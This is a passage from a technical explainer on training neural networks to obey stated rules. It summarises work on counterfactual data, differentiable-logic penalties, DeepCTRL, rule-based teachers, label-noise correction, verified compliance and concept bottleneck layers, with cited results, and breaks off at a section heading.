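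These results show that synthetic cases can make up for scarce data, but not that a network learned a user's rule. The random forest that labelled the synthetic cases learned its decision rules from the same real data, and on one dataset it misclassified 12.5% of the test cases. If the colour of a form predicted eligibility in the real files, the forest could use colour too, and the network would learn that shortcut from the forest's labels. TUTOR also samples from the whole distribution instead of concentrating on the boundary. Hassantabar and colleagues measured accuracy, not compliance with a stated rule.

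A realism check can even remove the most useful cases. Suppose the benefit office used a filter that discarded invented applicants whose combination of form colour and marital status never appeared in the past files. Only spouses had blue forms in those files, so the filter would discard a sister with a blue form, although she is the applicant who exposes the shortcut. A check should therefore remove impossible cases and keep unusual ones. Some impossible cases are harmless, such as the married five-year-olds in the age test for the benefit networks, because the rule still clearly determines whether they qualify.

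### Minimal edits to texts

A text has no list of features to vary, so researchers first asked people to make the changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. These revised texts are called counterfactual examples. Revising each review took about five minutes, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

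Networks trained only on original reviews often failed on the revised ones. A small network that reads text in both directions scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. BERT, a larger network pretrained on a large amount of text, had a smaller gap between the two before it was trained on revised reviews. Replacing half of 3,400 original training reviews with revised versions raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%, and also improved its accuracy on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

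Later tests on natural language inference were less encouraging. In this task, a network must decide whether one sentence makes a second sentence true, makes it false or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared two training sets of 8,300 sentence pairs, one of which consisted mostly of edited examples. Networks trained on the edited set did no better on sentences from other sources. They did worse on a test that added "and false is not true" to every second sentence, which leaves the answer unchanged. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the other set.

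Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that the average value of some feature $u$ in the original texts is $y\mu$. Each edit reverses the label but leaves $u$ unchanged. Among texts labelled $+1$, half are then originals, where $u$ averages $\mu$, and half are edited versions of texts labelled $-1$, where it averages $-\mu$. The overall average is

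$$E[u \mid y=+1] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0$$

and it is also zero for texts labelled $-1$. The feature no longer helps to predict the label, so training has no reason to use it. This is desirable if $u$ is a shortcut, such as the word "horror" in a film review. But the same thing happens to a genuine feature that no editor changed. Joshi and He prove that in this setting, edits to only a small part of the genuine signal can leave a network worse off than no edits at all.

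For the benefit rule, a developer must therefore include pairs for all six criteria. If every pair kept distance fixed and changed one of the other five criteria, distance would give no information about the answer within those pairs. The network could then rely on distance even less than before.

Joshi and He found the same effect in real sentences. They trained networks on 1,400 examples, half of them made by one type of edit. Networks trained on word insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% for networks trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. When the training set stayed the same size, using more types of edits improved accuracy on sentences from other sources. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports a related result for counterfactual examples made by translation. Training on examples in several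 languages worked noticeably better than training on English ones alone, particularly for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

Language models can now do the editing. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first found phrases that give away the answer. For example, in a standard training set of sentence pairs, whenever the second sentence contains "nobody is", it contradicts the first. A language model then rewrote the first sentence just enough to change the answer, leaving the second unchanged, so that the phrase appeared equally often with two different answers. Román Jaimes kept only the edits on which two language models, acting as judges, agreed.

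Half of the training mixture was ordinary examples, resampled each round, and half was examples from the edited pairs. After training, the network got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. However, the test pairs came from the same editing process, so the gain may partly reflect patterns typical of the language model that wrote them.

### When a program cannot apply the rule

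Labelling a new case requires someone or something that can apply the rule to it. This is easy when the case is a list of facts about an applicant, but a program cannot check a rule about tableware and bottles directly on the pixels of a photograph.

In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by combining parts of images whose contents people have already labelled. They train a network to judge whether an image satisfies a rule such as "if there is tableware, there is a bottle", which only an image with tableware and no bottle violates. If the training data contain no such image, the correct answer is always "satisfied", and the network can learn to give that answer for every image.

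In "chimera" training, the network receives features that an earlier network extracted from two different images. One image might show a laid table and the other a street without bottles. The first image determines the answer to "is there tableware?" and the second determines the answer to "is there a bottle?". The label follows logically from these answers, so a yes to the first question and a no to the second means that the rule is violated. This way, nobody has to create a realistic image of the violation. At test time, both sets of features come from the same image.

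The table shows average results for 77 rules. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the network ranks a random violation above a random case that satisfies the rule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fixed formula estimates the probability of each concept and combines the estimates as if the concepts were independent.

| Data | Rules | Fixed formula | Network without chimeras | Network with chimeras |
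|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, videos of colliding shapes | 26 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages, photographs | 16 | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| VidOR, videos of everyday scenes | 35 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

The main network judges each part of a rule separately, but a simpler network that judged the whole rule at once scored almost as well when trained with chimeras, at 0.829, 0.893 and 0.708. The gain therefore came mostly from the new training cases. These tests used real violations, so they are better evidence of transfer than tests on more chimeras would be. But the networks learned to detect violations in their inputs, which would not make a separate network that produces outputs more compliant.

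Some rules have no exact formula at all. Khani and Ribeiro, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (2023), consider the rule that mentioning a religion should not make a sentence count as positive or negative. Their method, CoAlign, relies on the user to label cases and on two networks to find the ones worth labelling:

1. The user labels a few sentences to which the rule applies.
2. A small "local" model learns from these sentences alone, while a "global" model learns from them together with all the other training data.
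3. A language model generates similar sentences, and the program looks for ones on which the two models disagree.
4. The user labels those sentences. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong.
5. The process repeats until the models no longer disagree on new sentences.

In one experiment, the rule covered product reviews that mentioned "battery life" or "my skin". The ten starting examples were misleading because every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. The researchers then added 50 more examples, with a highly accurate network standing in for the user. CoAlign reached 94.5% accuracy on the whole range of such reviews. Adding 50 random reviews from the misleading source instead gave 80.7%, slightly below the model's starting accuracy of 82.6%.

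CoAlign also reduced interference, in which teaching one rule damages another. For a pair of rules about duplicate questions, the researchers examined 50 cases in which adding the second rule changed the model's answer. With CoAlign, 7 of these changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 24 with AdaTest, an earlier tool.

CoAlign's way of choosing cases did only slightly better than the standard method of choosing the cases the model is least certain about. When all methods picked from an existing pool of sentences about two logical rules, CoAlign reached 91.9%, the standard method 91.6%, and random selection 89.6%.

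Four people also tried CoAlign on rules of their own. As the sentences came closer to the boundary, all four eventually could not decide on the right label. More training cannot settle such cases, because the user has not yet decided what the rule requires.

### Small, incomplete and inconsistent data

Real legal records are often scarce, incomplete or contradictory. Steging and colleagues imitated these problems one at a time in their 2023 study of the right to a fair trial. They took the correct verdict for each artificial case from a model of Article 6 designed by legal experts.

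Near-miss training helped most when the training set was small, as it usually is in law. The researchers simulated missing facts by replacing some of the 1s and 0s with 0.5. Near-miss training gave better results at every level of missing facts except when no facts were left, where neither kind of network could do better than chance.

To imitate inconsistent records, they reversed some of the facts and left the verdicts unchanged. On the ordinary test, the advantage of near-miss training disappeared once about 30% of the facts were wrong, sooner than on the dedicated tests. One likely reason is that a near-miss case depends on a single issue. Reversing one fact may make all five issues true while the label is still "no violation", so the case teaches the opposite of the rule.

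The researchers acknowledge that real errors would look different. Facts missing from a court's file are often irrelevant to the verdict, and changes in how courts interpret the law would alter verdicts rather than facts. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates random errors in the data, which are easier to withstand than a consistent bias.

### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Synthetic cases change the mix of training examples, which can make a network less accurate on ordinary cases. This happened in the benefit experiment, mainly with the smaller training sets. Most refused applicants in the ordinary test fail several criteria, but a near-miss set contains no such applicants, and a network trained on a small set is less likely to generalize correctly to them.

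The score of Román Jaimes's network on ordinary sentence pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Such a loss is not inevitable, since near-miss training slightly improved the ordinary score in the Article 6 study.

The result also depends on whether the new cases replace ordinary ones or add to them. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with revised versions lowered accuracy on original reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals left accuracy on original reviews at 93.2% and raised accuracy on revised ones from 88.3% to 93.9%.

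Replacing synthetic cases with real ones can also lower accuracy. Rajput and colleagues replaced 40% of the synthetic rule cases in their training mixture with questions about real privacy policies. The resulting model was 77.7% accurate on questions about contracts, which it had not trained on, compared with 87.0% for a model that continued training on synthetic cases only. They could not tell whether the lower accuracy came from adding the privacy questions or from removing synthetic cases.

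## What happens when breaking the rule is penalised during training?

A developer can also add a penalty for breaking the rule to the loss. The benefit rule fixes the answer for every applicant, so penalising a wrong answer about a synthetic applicant has much the same effect as adding that applicant to the data with the right label. Penalties are more useful for rules that allow several answers. The rule that a score must not fall as age rises does not determine any applicant's label, but the program can still penalise violations, even among unlabelled applicants.

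### The weight of the penalty

In the combined loss $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$, the weight $\lambda$ matters most where the labels and the rule disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that two applicants differ only in age. A clerk has wrongly recorded the 62-year-old as eligible (1) and the 70-year-old as ineligible (0), although scores must not fall with age. If the network gives them the scores $s$ and $t$, and the task loss is the squared error, the combined loss is

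$$(1-s)^2 + t^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, s-t)$$

For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this is lowest at $s = 1-\lambda/2$ and $t = \lambda/2$, which leaves a violation of $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the network still breaks the rule. With $\lambda = 1$ both scores are 0.5 and the violation disappears, but the scores fit the labels less well. The rule doesn't determine which of the two labels is wrong, so the network satisfies it without finding the right answer.

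The shape of the penalty also affects how much violation remains. If the developer penalises the square of the violation, the remaining violation is $1/(1+2\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero.

When a rule is true and the data are noisy or scarce, a penalty can improve accuracy as well as compliance. Seo and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the double pendulum, with the rule that its predicted energy must not rise. All three weights improved both accuracy and compliance. A weight of 1 gave the highest compliance rate, but slightly larger errors than a weight of 0.1.

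The Lagrangian dual method adjusts $\lambda$ during training instead of fixing it beforehand. The program trains the network for a while, measures the remaining violation, raises $\lambda$ in proportion to it, and repeats. In the example above, if each increase is half the remaining violation, $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. It approaches 1, the smallest weight that removes the violation. A real network only approximately minimises the loss at each stage, so the process can be unstable.

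### Turning logic into a penalty

Training needs a penalty that changes gradually with the weights. A program that outputs only "kept" or "broken" usually gives the same result after a small change to the weights, so its output doesn't show which way to adjust them. For a numerical limit such as $r \le \tau$, the developer can use $\max(r-\tau, 0)$, the amount by which $r$ exceeds the limit, as the penalty. Rules containing "and", "or" and "not" require a differentiable logic, which replaces these words with arithmetic.

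One option is product logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1. "Not A" becomes $1-a$, "A and B" becomes $ab$, and "A or B" becomes $a+b-ab$. Another, Łukasiewicz logic, uses $\max(a+b-1, 0)$ for "and" and $\min(a+b, 1)$ for "or".

The choice of logic can determine whether the network learns anything from the rule. Suppose a developer writes the rule "exactly one of three outputs is true" as "at least one is true, and no two are true together", and the network gives the outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In Łukasiewicz logic, every part of the rewritten rule has a truth value of 1, so the penalty is zero even though the network is far from certain. Product logic gives the whole rule a truth value of 0.61, so the network is still penalised.

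Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this dependence on wording. Their semantic loss treats the outputs as independent random events and calculates the probability that the rule holds. For a rule $\alpha$ and output probabilities $p_i$, it is proportional to

$$-\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1-p_i)$$

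where the sum covers every combination $x$ of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule. In the example there are three such combinations:

- Only the first output is true: $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.504$.
- Only the second is true: $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.054$.
- Only the third is true: $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.024$.

The probability that the rule holds is therefore 0.582, and the loss is $-\log 0.582$, or about 0.54. Raising the first probability or lowering either of the others would reduce the loss. The loss thus favours whichever output already has the highest probability, even if that output is wrong.

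Penalising rule-breaking helps when a network is usually right but has few labelled examples to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding the semantic loss for the rule "exactly one digit" raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, the loss made almost no difference, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

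They also tested harder rules. In one task, the network had to mark the edges of a shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some edges randomly deleted. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others. An answer is valid if it forms a path between the right points in the first task or a complete ranking in the second, even if that path or ranking is wrong.

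| Task | Training | Individual outputs correct | Whole answer correct | Whole answer valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Labels only | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Path | With semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| Ranking | Labels only | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Ranking | With semantic loss | 72.4% | 13.6% | 55.3% |

The penalty raised the compliance rate tenfold for paths and twentyfold for rankings, but 30% of the predicted paths were still invalid. Most of the valid paths were wrong, so the penalty improved validity more than correctness.

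Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 24 edges allow about 17 million. Xu and colleagues instead convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same result. For the "exactly one" rule, the computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. For some other rules, building an exact circuit is itself hard.

### Satisfying "if A then B" by denying A

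Many rules have the form "if A then B". In product logic the truth value is $1 - a(1-b)$, and this is also the probability used by the semantic loss. Training can raise it by making B more likely or A less likely. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = -(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b} = a$$

so each step lowers $a$ in proportion to $1-b$ and raises $b$ in proportion to $a$.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives the example of the rule "if it is a raven, it is black". A network starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", and training on the rule alone can end at about 0.3 and 1. The rule now holds, but the network's output no longer favours "raven". Call the two numbers $a$ for "raven" and $b$ for "black". If both can move freely in very small steps, the slopes keep $a^2 - (1-b)^2$ constant at $0.36 - 0.25 = 0.11$, so when $b$ reaches 1, $a$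 is $\sqrt{0.11}$, or 0.33. If "black" started at 0.3 instead, "raven" would reach 0 first and "black" would stop at 0.64, so the rule would hold only because "raven" was 0.

In a real dataset, most of the pressure to deny A can come from irrelevant cases. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) that most objects are neither ravens nor black. For such an object, the values for "raven" and "black" are both near 0, so the slope for "black" is close to 0 while the slope for "raven" is close to its maximum of 1. Each of these objects therefore pushes the network towards labelling fewer objects as ravens.

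*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) shows the result in a small experiment. The data had four shapes and four colours, and every circle was blue. The network was given labels for shapes only, plus either the rule "if blue, then circle" or the rule "if circle, then blue". Before training on the rule, it predicted the colours correctly. Afterwards, it avoided calling anything blue. With the second rule, it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them.

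Their remedy gives less weight to cases with a small rule loss, many of which are irrelevant. The program can ignore cases below a threshold or square each loss $\ell$. Squaring multiplies the slope by $2\ell$, so a case with a loss of 0.05 has a tenth of its former influence. He and colleagues report better results than with ordinary logical losses, especially when labels are scarce or some rules are missing. More labels for A also help, because the task loss then penalises the network for wrongly predicting that A is false. Neither remedy guarantees that A and B have their intended meanings inside the network.

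The problem arises only when the network predicts A. If A is a fact in the input, such as capital above £3,000, the network cannot change it and must adjust B.

### DeepCTRL: adjusting the rule after training

A fixed $\lambda$ forces the developer to choose the balance before training. Seo and colleagues designed DeepCTRL so that users can change it afterwards without retraining. The network has two encoders, groups of layers that each turn the input $x$ into a list of internal features. The data encoder produces $z_d$ and the rule encoder produces $z_r$. A decision block, made of further layers, receives both lists joined end to end:

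$$z = \alpha z_r \oplus (1-\alpha) z_d$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the rule. It also sets the balance of the loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rule}} + \rho(1-\alpha) L_{\text{task}}$$

For each small batch of training examples, the program draws a new $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the decision block receives almost nothing from the data encoder, and the loss depends almost entirely on the rule. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the reverse is true. Each encoder therefore learns mainly from its own part of the loss.

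The draws come from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, so about 81% of them fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Seo and colleagues found that evenly spread draws worked worse. They also tried joining the two lists without weighting them by $\alpha$, which gave larger errors at intermediate strengths.

The factor $\rho$ keeps one loss from dominating the other. It equals the initial rule loss divided by the initial task loss and stays fixed during training. If the rule loss starts at 50 and the task loss at 0.5, $\rho$ is 100, and both parts start on the same scale.

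Some rules have no formula that the program can differentiate directly. "Sales fall when the price rises" is one, because it concerns how the output responds to a change in the input. DeepCTRL handles such rules by perturbing the input:

1. Predict sales $\hat y$ at the actual price.
2. Raise the price by a random amount of up to 10% and predict sales $\hat y_p$ again.
3. Add $\max(\hat y_p - \hat y, 0)$, the amount by which predicted sales rose, as the rule loss.

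If predicted sales rise from 100 to 104, the penalty is 4, and if they fall, it is zero. The second prediction added little to the training time. In the health test, larger perturbations made the network less accurate when the rule was strong.

**Physics.** The network predicted the next state of the double pendulum from the current one and was penalised for predicting any increase in energy. DeepCTRL predicted more accurately than a network trained without the rule. To compare it with a fixed penalty, Seo and colleagues chose each method's strength so that compliance exceeded 90% on validation data, a set kept aside for such choices. On the test data, compliance fell to 80.2% for DeepCTRL and 71.6% for the fixed penalty.

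The Lagrangian dual method was tuned in two ways. The version with the smallest validation error had larger test errors and lower compliance than the other methods. The version with the highest validation compliance had smaller errors, but only 50% of its test predictions obeyed the rule.

DeepCTRL's errors were smallest when only about 60% of its predictions complied with the rule, even though the rule is a law of physics. If friction removes little energy between two predictions, a tiny error is enough to make the energy appear to rise, which counts as a full violation in the compliance rate. A network can avoid such violations by overestimating the energy loss, but this makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

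**Retail.** The task was to forecast weekly sales of goods, split into three groups by how strongly their sales had fallen when prices rose. DeepCTRL's errors were smaller than those of the network without the rule in the two groups where this relationship was stronger, and larger in the group where it was weakest. The Lagrangian dual method did well in the middle group but much worse in the group with the strongest relationship, which Seo and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

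They then applied networks trained on the middle group to the weakest one. DeepCTRL's average error was 0.045, compared with 0.050 for a network trained without the rule. This comparison somewhat favours DeepCTRL, because finding the best rule strength $\alpha$ for new goods requires some of their sales figures, which the other network did not use. For goods whose sales had risen with price, the best strength was 0, so the rule did not help.

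**Health.** The network predicted cardiovascular disease from 11 facts about a patient, under the rule that higher systolic blood pressure must mean higher predicted risk. Seo and colleagues deliberately trained it on a group in which 70% of patients broke the usual pattern, being ill with lower pressure or healthy with higher pressure. On similar patients, the network without the rule did better than DeepCTRL at every rule strength $\alpha$. When 77% of the new patients fitted the usual pattern, DeepCTRL's errors shrank steadily as the user raised $\alpha$ to 1. When only 40% did, an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 worked best.

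The retail and health tests show that an adjustable rule can help a network adapt to new data, but they report errors, not compliance rates. Only the pendulum test measures how well DeepCTRL obeys its rule.

### A teacher that follows the rule

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, use a rule to correct the network's answers and then train the network on the corrections. They call the network the student and the corrected version the teacher. The teacher has no weights of its own. If the student gives an answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$, the teacher's probability for one rule is

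$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-C\lambda\,(1 - r(x,y))}$$

where $r$ is the truth value of the rule for that answer, $\lambda$ is the developer's confidence in the rule and $C$ is a general strength. This formula gives the probabilities that stay as close as possible to the student's while paying a price for violations.

Hu and colleagues' main example concerns sentences of the form "A but B", whose overall sentiment should match that of B. Suppose the student gives "the acting is superb but the plot is dull" a 0.6 chance of being positive and "the plot is dull" alone a 0.1 chance. Under their formula, the rule has a truth value of 0.55 if the sentence is positive and 0.95 if it is negative. With $C\lambda = 5$, the teacher's probability of "positive" would be 0.17. They used $C\lambda = 400$, so the second clause almost completely determined their teacher's prediction.

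The student trains on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's answers. The teacher's share starts low, because the student's early answers are poor, and grows during training. The program recalculates the teacher at every step. After training, users can run the student alone or apply the formula again and use the teacher.

On a standard set of film reviews, accuracy was 87.2% without the rule, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Training with an ordinary penalty for disagreement between a sentence and its second clause gave 87.5%. On two other sets of reviews, the student gained less than one percentage point.

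The student may not absorb the whole rule. In another task, the network labelled names of people, places and organisations in text, and the rules barred some labels from following others. The network scored 89.55 out of 100 without these rules. The teacher, which gave forbidden sequences a probability of zero, scored 91.11. The student, without the formula, scored only 89.80, losing most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy in both tasks, so these scores do not show how often the student broke the rules.

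### Using rules to find bad labels

A rule can also expose mistakes in the training data. *DOST* (Saha, Garain and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that give several labels to one input, with rules that forbid certain pairs of labels. For example, a heart recording cannot show both normal sinus rhythm and atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), so if a recording has both labels, at least one is wrong.

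A developer could delete such files, but DOST makes some use of them:

1. Separate the training cases whose labels break a rule from the rest.
2. Train on the rest in the ordinary way.
3. For each contradictory case, ignore the labels and ask a slightly older copy of the network for its most confident prediction.
4. Look up which labels the rules forbid alongside that prediction, and penalise the current network for giving them high probabilities.

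If the older copy gives atrial fibrillation its highest probability and the current network gives normal sinus rhythm a probability of 0.3, the penalty is proportional to $-\log 0.7$, or about 0.36. This case teaches the network only that the two labels exclude each other, not that the patient has atrial fibrillation. If the older copy's prediction is wrong, the penalty may lower the probability of the correct label.

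The researchers tested DOST on heart recordings with 24 possible labels, using rules they had written with cardiologists. They varied the share of training cases with contradictory labels. The table gives the average number of rule violations per 100 predictions. A network trained without contradictory labels averaged 3.57.

| Contradictory training cases | Trained on all labels as given | Contradictory cases deleted | DOST |
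|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 14.90 | 4.42 | 3.82 |
| 25% | 18.09 | 4.22 | 2.46 |
| 37.5% | 21.61 | 5.67 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 23.66 | 10.07 | 1.61 |

At 12.5% noise, the difference between DOST and deletion is smaller than the variation between runs. DOST's advantage grows with the noise, and at higher levels it broke fewer rules than the network trained on clean labels. This is probably because the penalty applies only to contradictory cases, so more noise means more training on the rules. Saha and colleagues did not compare DOST with an ordinary penalty applied to every case, which might have achieved the same compliance without any noise.

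DOST also improved accuracy. On photographs of everyday objects with 50% contradictory cases, it scored 0.791, compared with 0.673 for training on all the labels and 0.771 for deletion. Training on clean labels scored 0.809. The method cannot detect a wrong label that breaks no rule, such as atrial fibrillation recorded alone for a healthy patient.

### Inputs that training did not sample

All these methods calculate penalties on particular inputs, so the network may still break the rule on others. Developers can reduce this risk with adversarial training, which searches for violations during training. Starting from a training case, the program repeatedly changes the input, within a chosen region, in the direction that increases the rule loss. It then trains the network on the worst input it finds.

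In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues penalised rule-breaking while training a network to read handwritten digits. The rule was that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change any output by more than 0.05. Without the penalty, the network complied on 85.6% of randomly altered images but only 0.5% of those found by an adversarial search. With a penalty based on DL2, a differentiable logic designed for neural networks, it complied on 98.1% of the random images and 92.4% of the adversarial ones, while its accuracy on digits fell from 99.3% to 97.0%. With fuzzy logic instead of DL2, compliance was similar, but accuracy fell to 86.3%.

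A network steering a small gliding drone also became less accurate when trained to comply. One rule required it to pitch the drone up under certain conditions, and without a penalty it never did. With DL2, it complied on all the random tests and 95.3% of the adversarial ones, but its average steering error more than tripled.

An adversarial search can miss violations, so even these figures may be too high. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) used a verification program to check the whole region around each of a sample of test images. Each check was limited to 30 seconds. They compared several differentiable logics, including their own, QLL, and the table shows three of these. The clothing rule requires the correct type of garment to outscore all footwear, and vice versa. The dice rule requires the network to report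 exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The digit rule requires the correct digit to keep the highest score.

| Rule | Logic | Accuracy | No violation found by search | Proved to comply | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | None | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing | STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Clothing | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
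| Dice | None | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Dice | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Dice | STL | 82.9% | 41.8% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Dice | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Digits | None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits | STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Digits | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

For the dice rule, the search found no violation around 90% of images for the network trained with DL2, but the verification program could prove compliance for only 3.2%. For the networks trained with four fuzzy logics, it proved compliance for 2.9% to 5.9%, also below the 6.2% for the network trained without the rule. For the digit rule, the search found no violation on 92% to 95% of images for the networks trained with fuzzy logics, but the program proved compliance for none of the images it checked.

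One reason is that the search follows the slope of the same loss that the network trained on. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the slope disappears once the rule holds, so a search that starts from a compliant input has no direction to follow. The same flaw makes training miss nearby violations and makes the test too easy. In QLL, a value below zero means that the rule holds with room to spare, and the slope continues there. QLL also replaces "A and B" with

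$$\frac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure violation and a larger $p$ brings the result closer to the larger of the two. With $p = 5$ and violations of 0.2 and 0.1, about 62% of the correction goes to the worse violation and 38% to the other. Taking the maximum would ignore the smaller one entirely.

QLL's lead is less certain than the averages suggest. Its 46.0% on the digit rule has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five runs, and it tied with STL on another digit rule. The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for the clothing rule, but its main table gives 87.2%. The networks and datasets were small, and the researchers say they cannot fully explain why QLL works better. Earlier in 2026, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* called it unclear which logic best suits this kind of training.

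Mathematical proofs about the penalty can prevent errors in translating a rule into training code. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier and Whyte (2022) wrote a loss for rules about sequences of events, such as a robot avoiding an obstacle at every step. They used a proof checker to show that, as a smoothing setting approaches zero, the loss for a given path approaches zero exactly when the path obeys the rule. They generated the training code from the checked definitions because they had found that the code for an earlier method did not always match its published description. Even with a correct loss, the network can still break the rule on a path that it never produced in training.

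*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a low loss must guarantee that the network satisfies the rule. Flinkow and colleagues have not proved this guarantee for the loss measured on test data, so their networks still need separate verification. Each successful verification covers only the region around one image, whereas an output layer that cannot break the rule would satisfy it for every input.

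## How does a bottleneck layer of chosen features work?

Synthetic cases and penalties mostly shape a network's answers, so the network can still compute those answers from features that nobody chose. A bottleneck layer limits this because all information must pass through its units, each of which stands for a concept that people have named. A network for the benefit rule could have six such units, one per criterion, and would have to compute its answer from their values alone.

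### The architecture

The idea is older than modern deep learning, but ordinary networks overtook the early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any network into one with a bottleneck. The developer resizes one layer so that it has as many units as there are concepts, and adds a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. The network then has two parts. The first, $g$, turns the input $x$ into concept predictions, and the second, $f$, turns those predictions into the answer:

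$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Every training example needs a label for each concept as well as for the answer. The finished network needs only the input.

A network trained on the ordinary benefit cases described earlier could ignore age with little increase in its loss, because so few refusals depended on age alone. If every file also has concept labels, which record whether each criterion holds, every case helps to train the age unit. A mistake about age then raises the loss even when the applicant would be refused anyway for having too much capital. The unit still needs cases near 60 and 65 to learn the exact thresholds.

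The second part can learn from data, but someone who knows the rule can also write it by hand. In the benefit example, the final step could multiply the values of the six units, so a single zero means refusal. If every unit is 0.9, the product is only 0.53, so the developer may prefer to round each unit to 0 or 1 first. The answer will then always match the units, but the units can still be wrong. If the age unit switches on at 45, the network will approve women of 45 who meet the other criteria.

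### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what the concept units can carry.

**Independent training** teaches the two parts separately. The first learns to predict the concept labels from the input, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Because the second part doesn't train on predicted concepts, it cannot learn to exploit any extra information in the predictions. The disadvantage is that the second part learns from labels that are exactly 0 or 1 but must later work with uncertain values such as 0.6.

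**Sequential training** uses the same first part but trains the second part on the first part's predictions. The second part can then adjust to patterns in these predictions. For example, if the "spouse" unit often gives 0.6 for people who are married, the second part can learn to treat 0.6 as a yes. It can also learn to use any other information that the exact values happen to contain.

**Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to reduce

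$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},\,j}$$

where the sum covers all the concepts. The task loss now also shapes the concept units, so they can come to carry whatever helps with the answer. How far this goes depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that an applicant is married and the "spouse" unit moves from 0.9 to 0.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, the concept loss rises by 0.59. At $\lambda = 0.01$, this adds only 0.006 to the total, and raising the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.91 is enough to pay for it. At $\lambda = 1$ it is not. When units carry information beyond their concepts, researchers call it leakage, and the next section examines how often it happens.

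### Correcting a unit by hand

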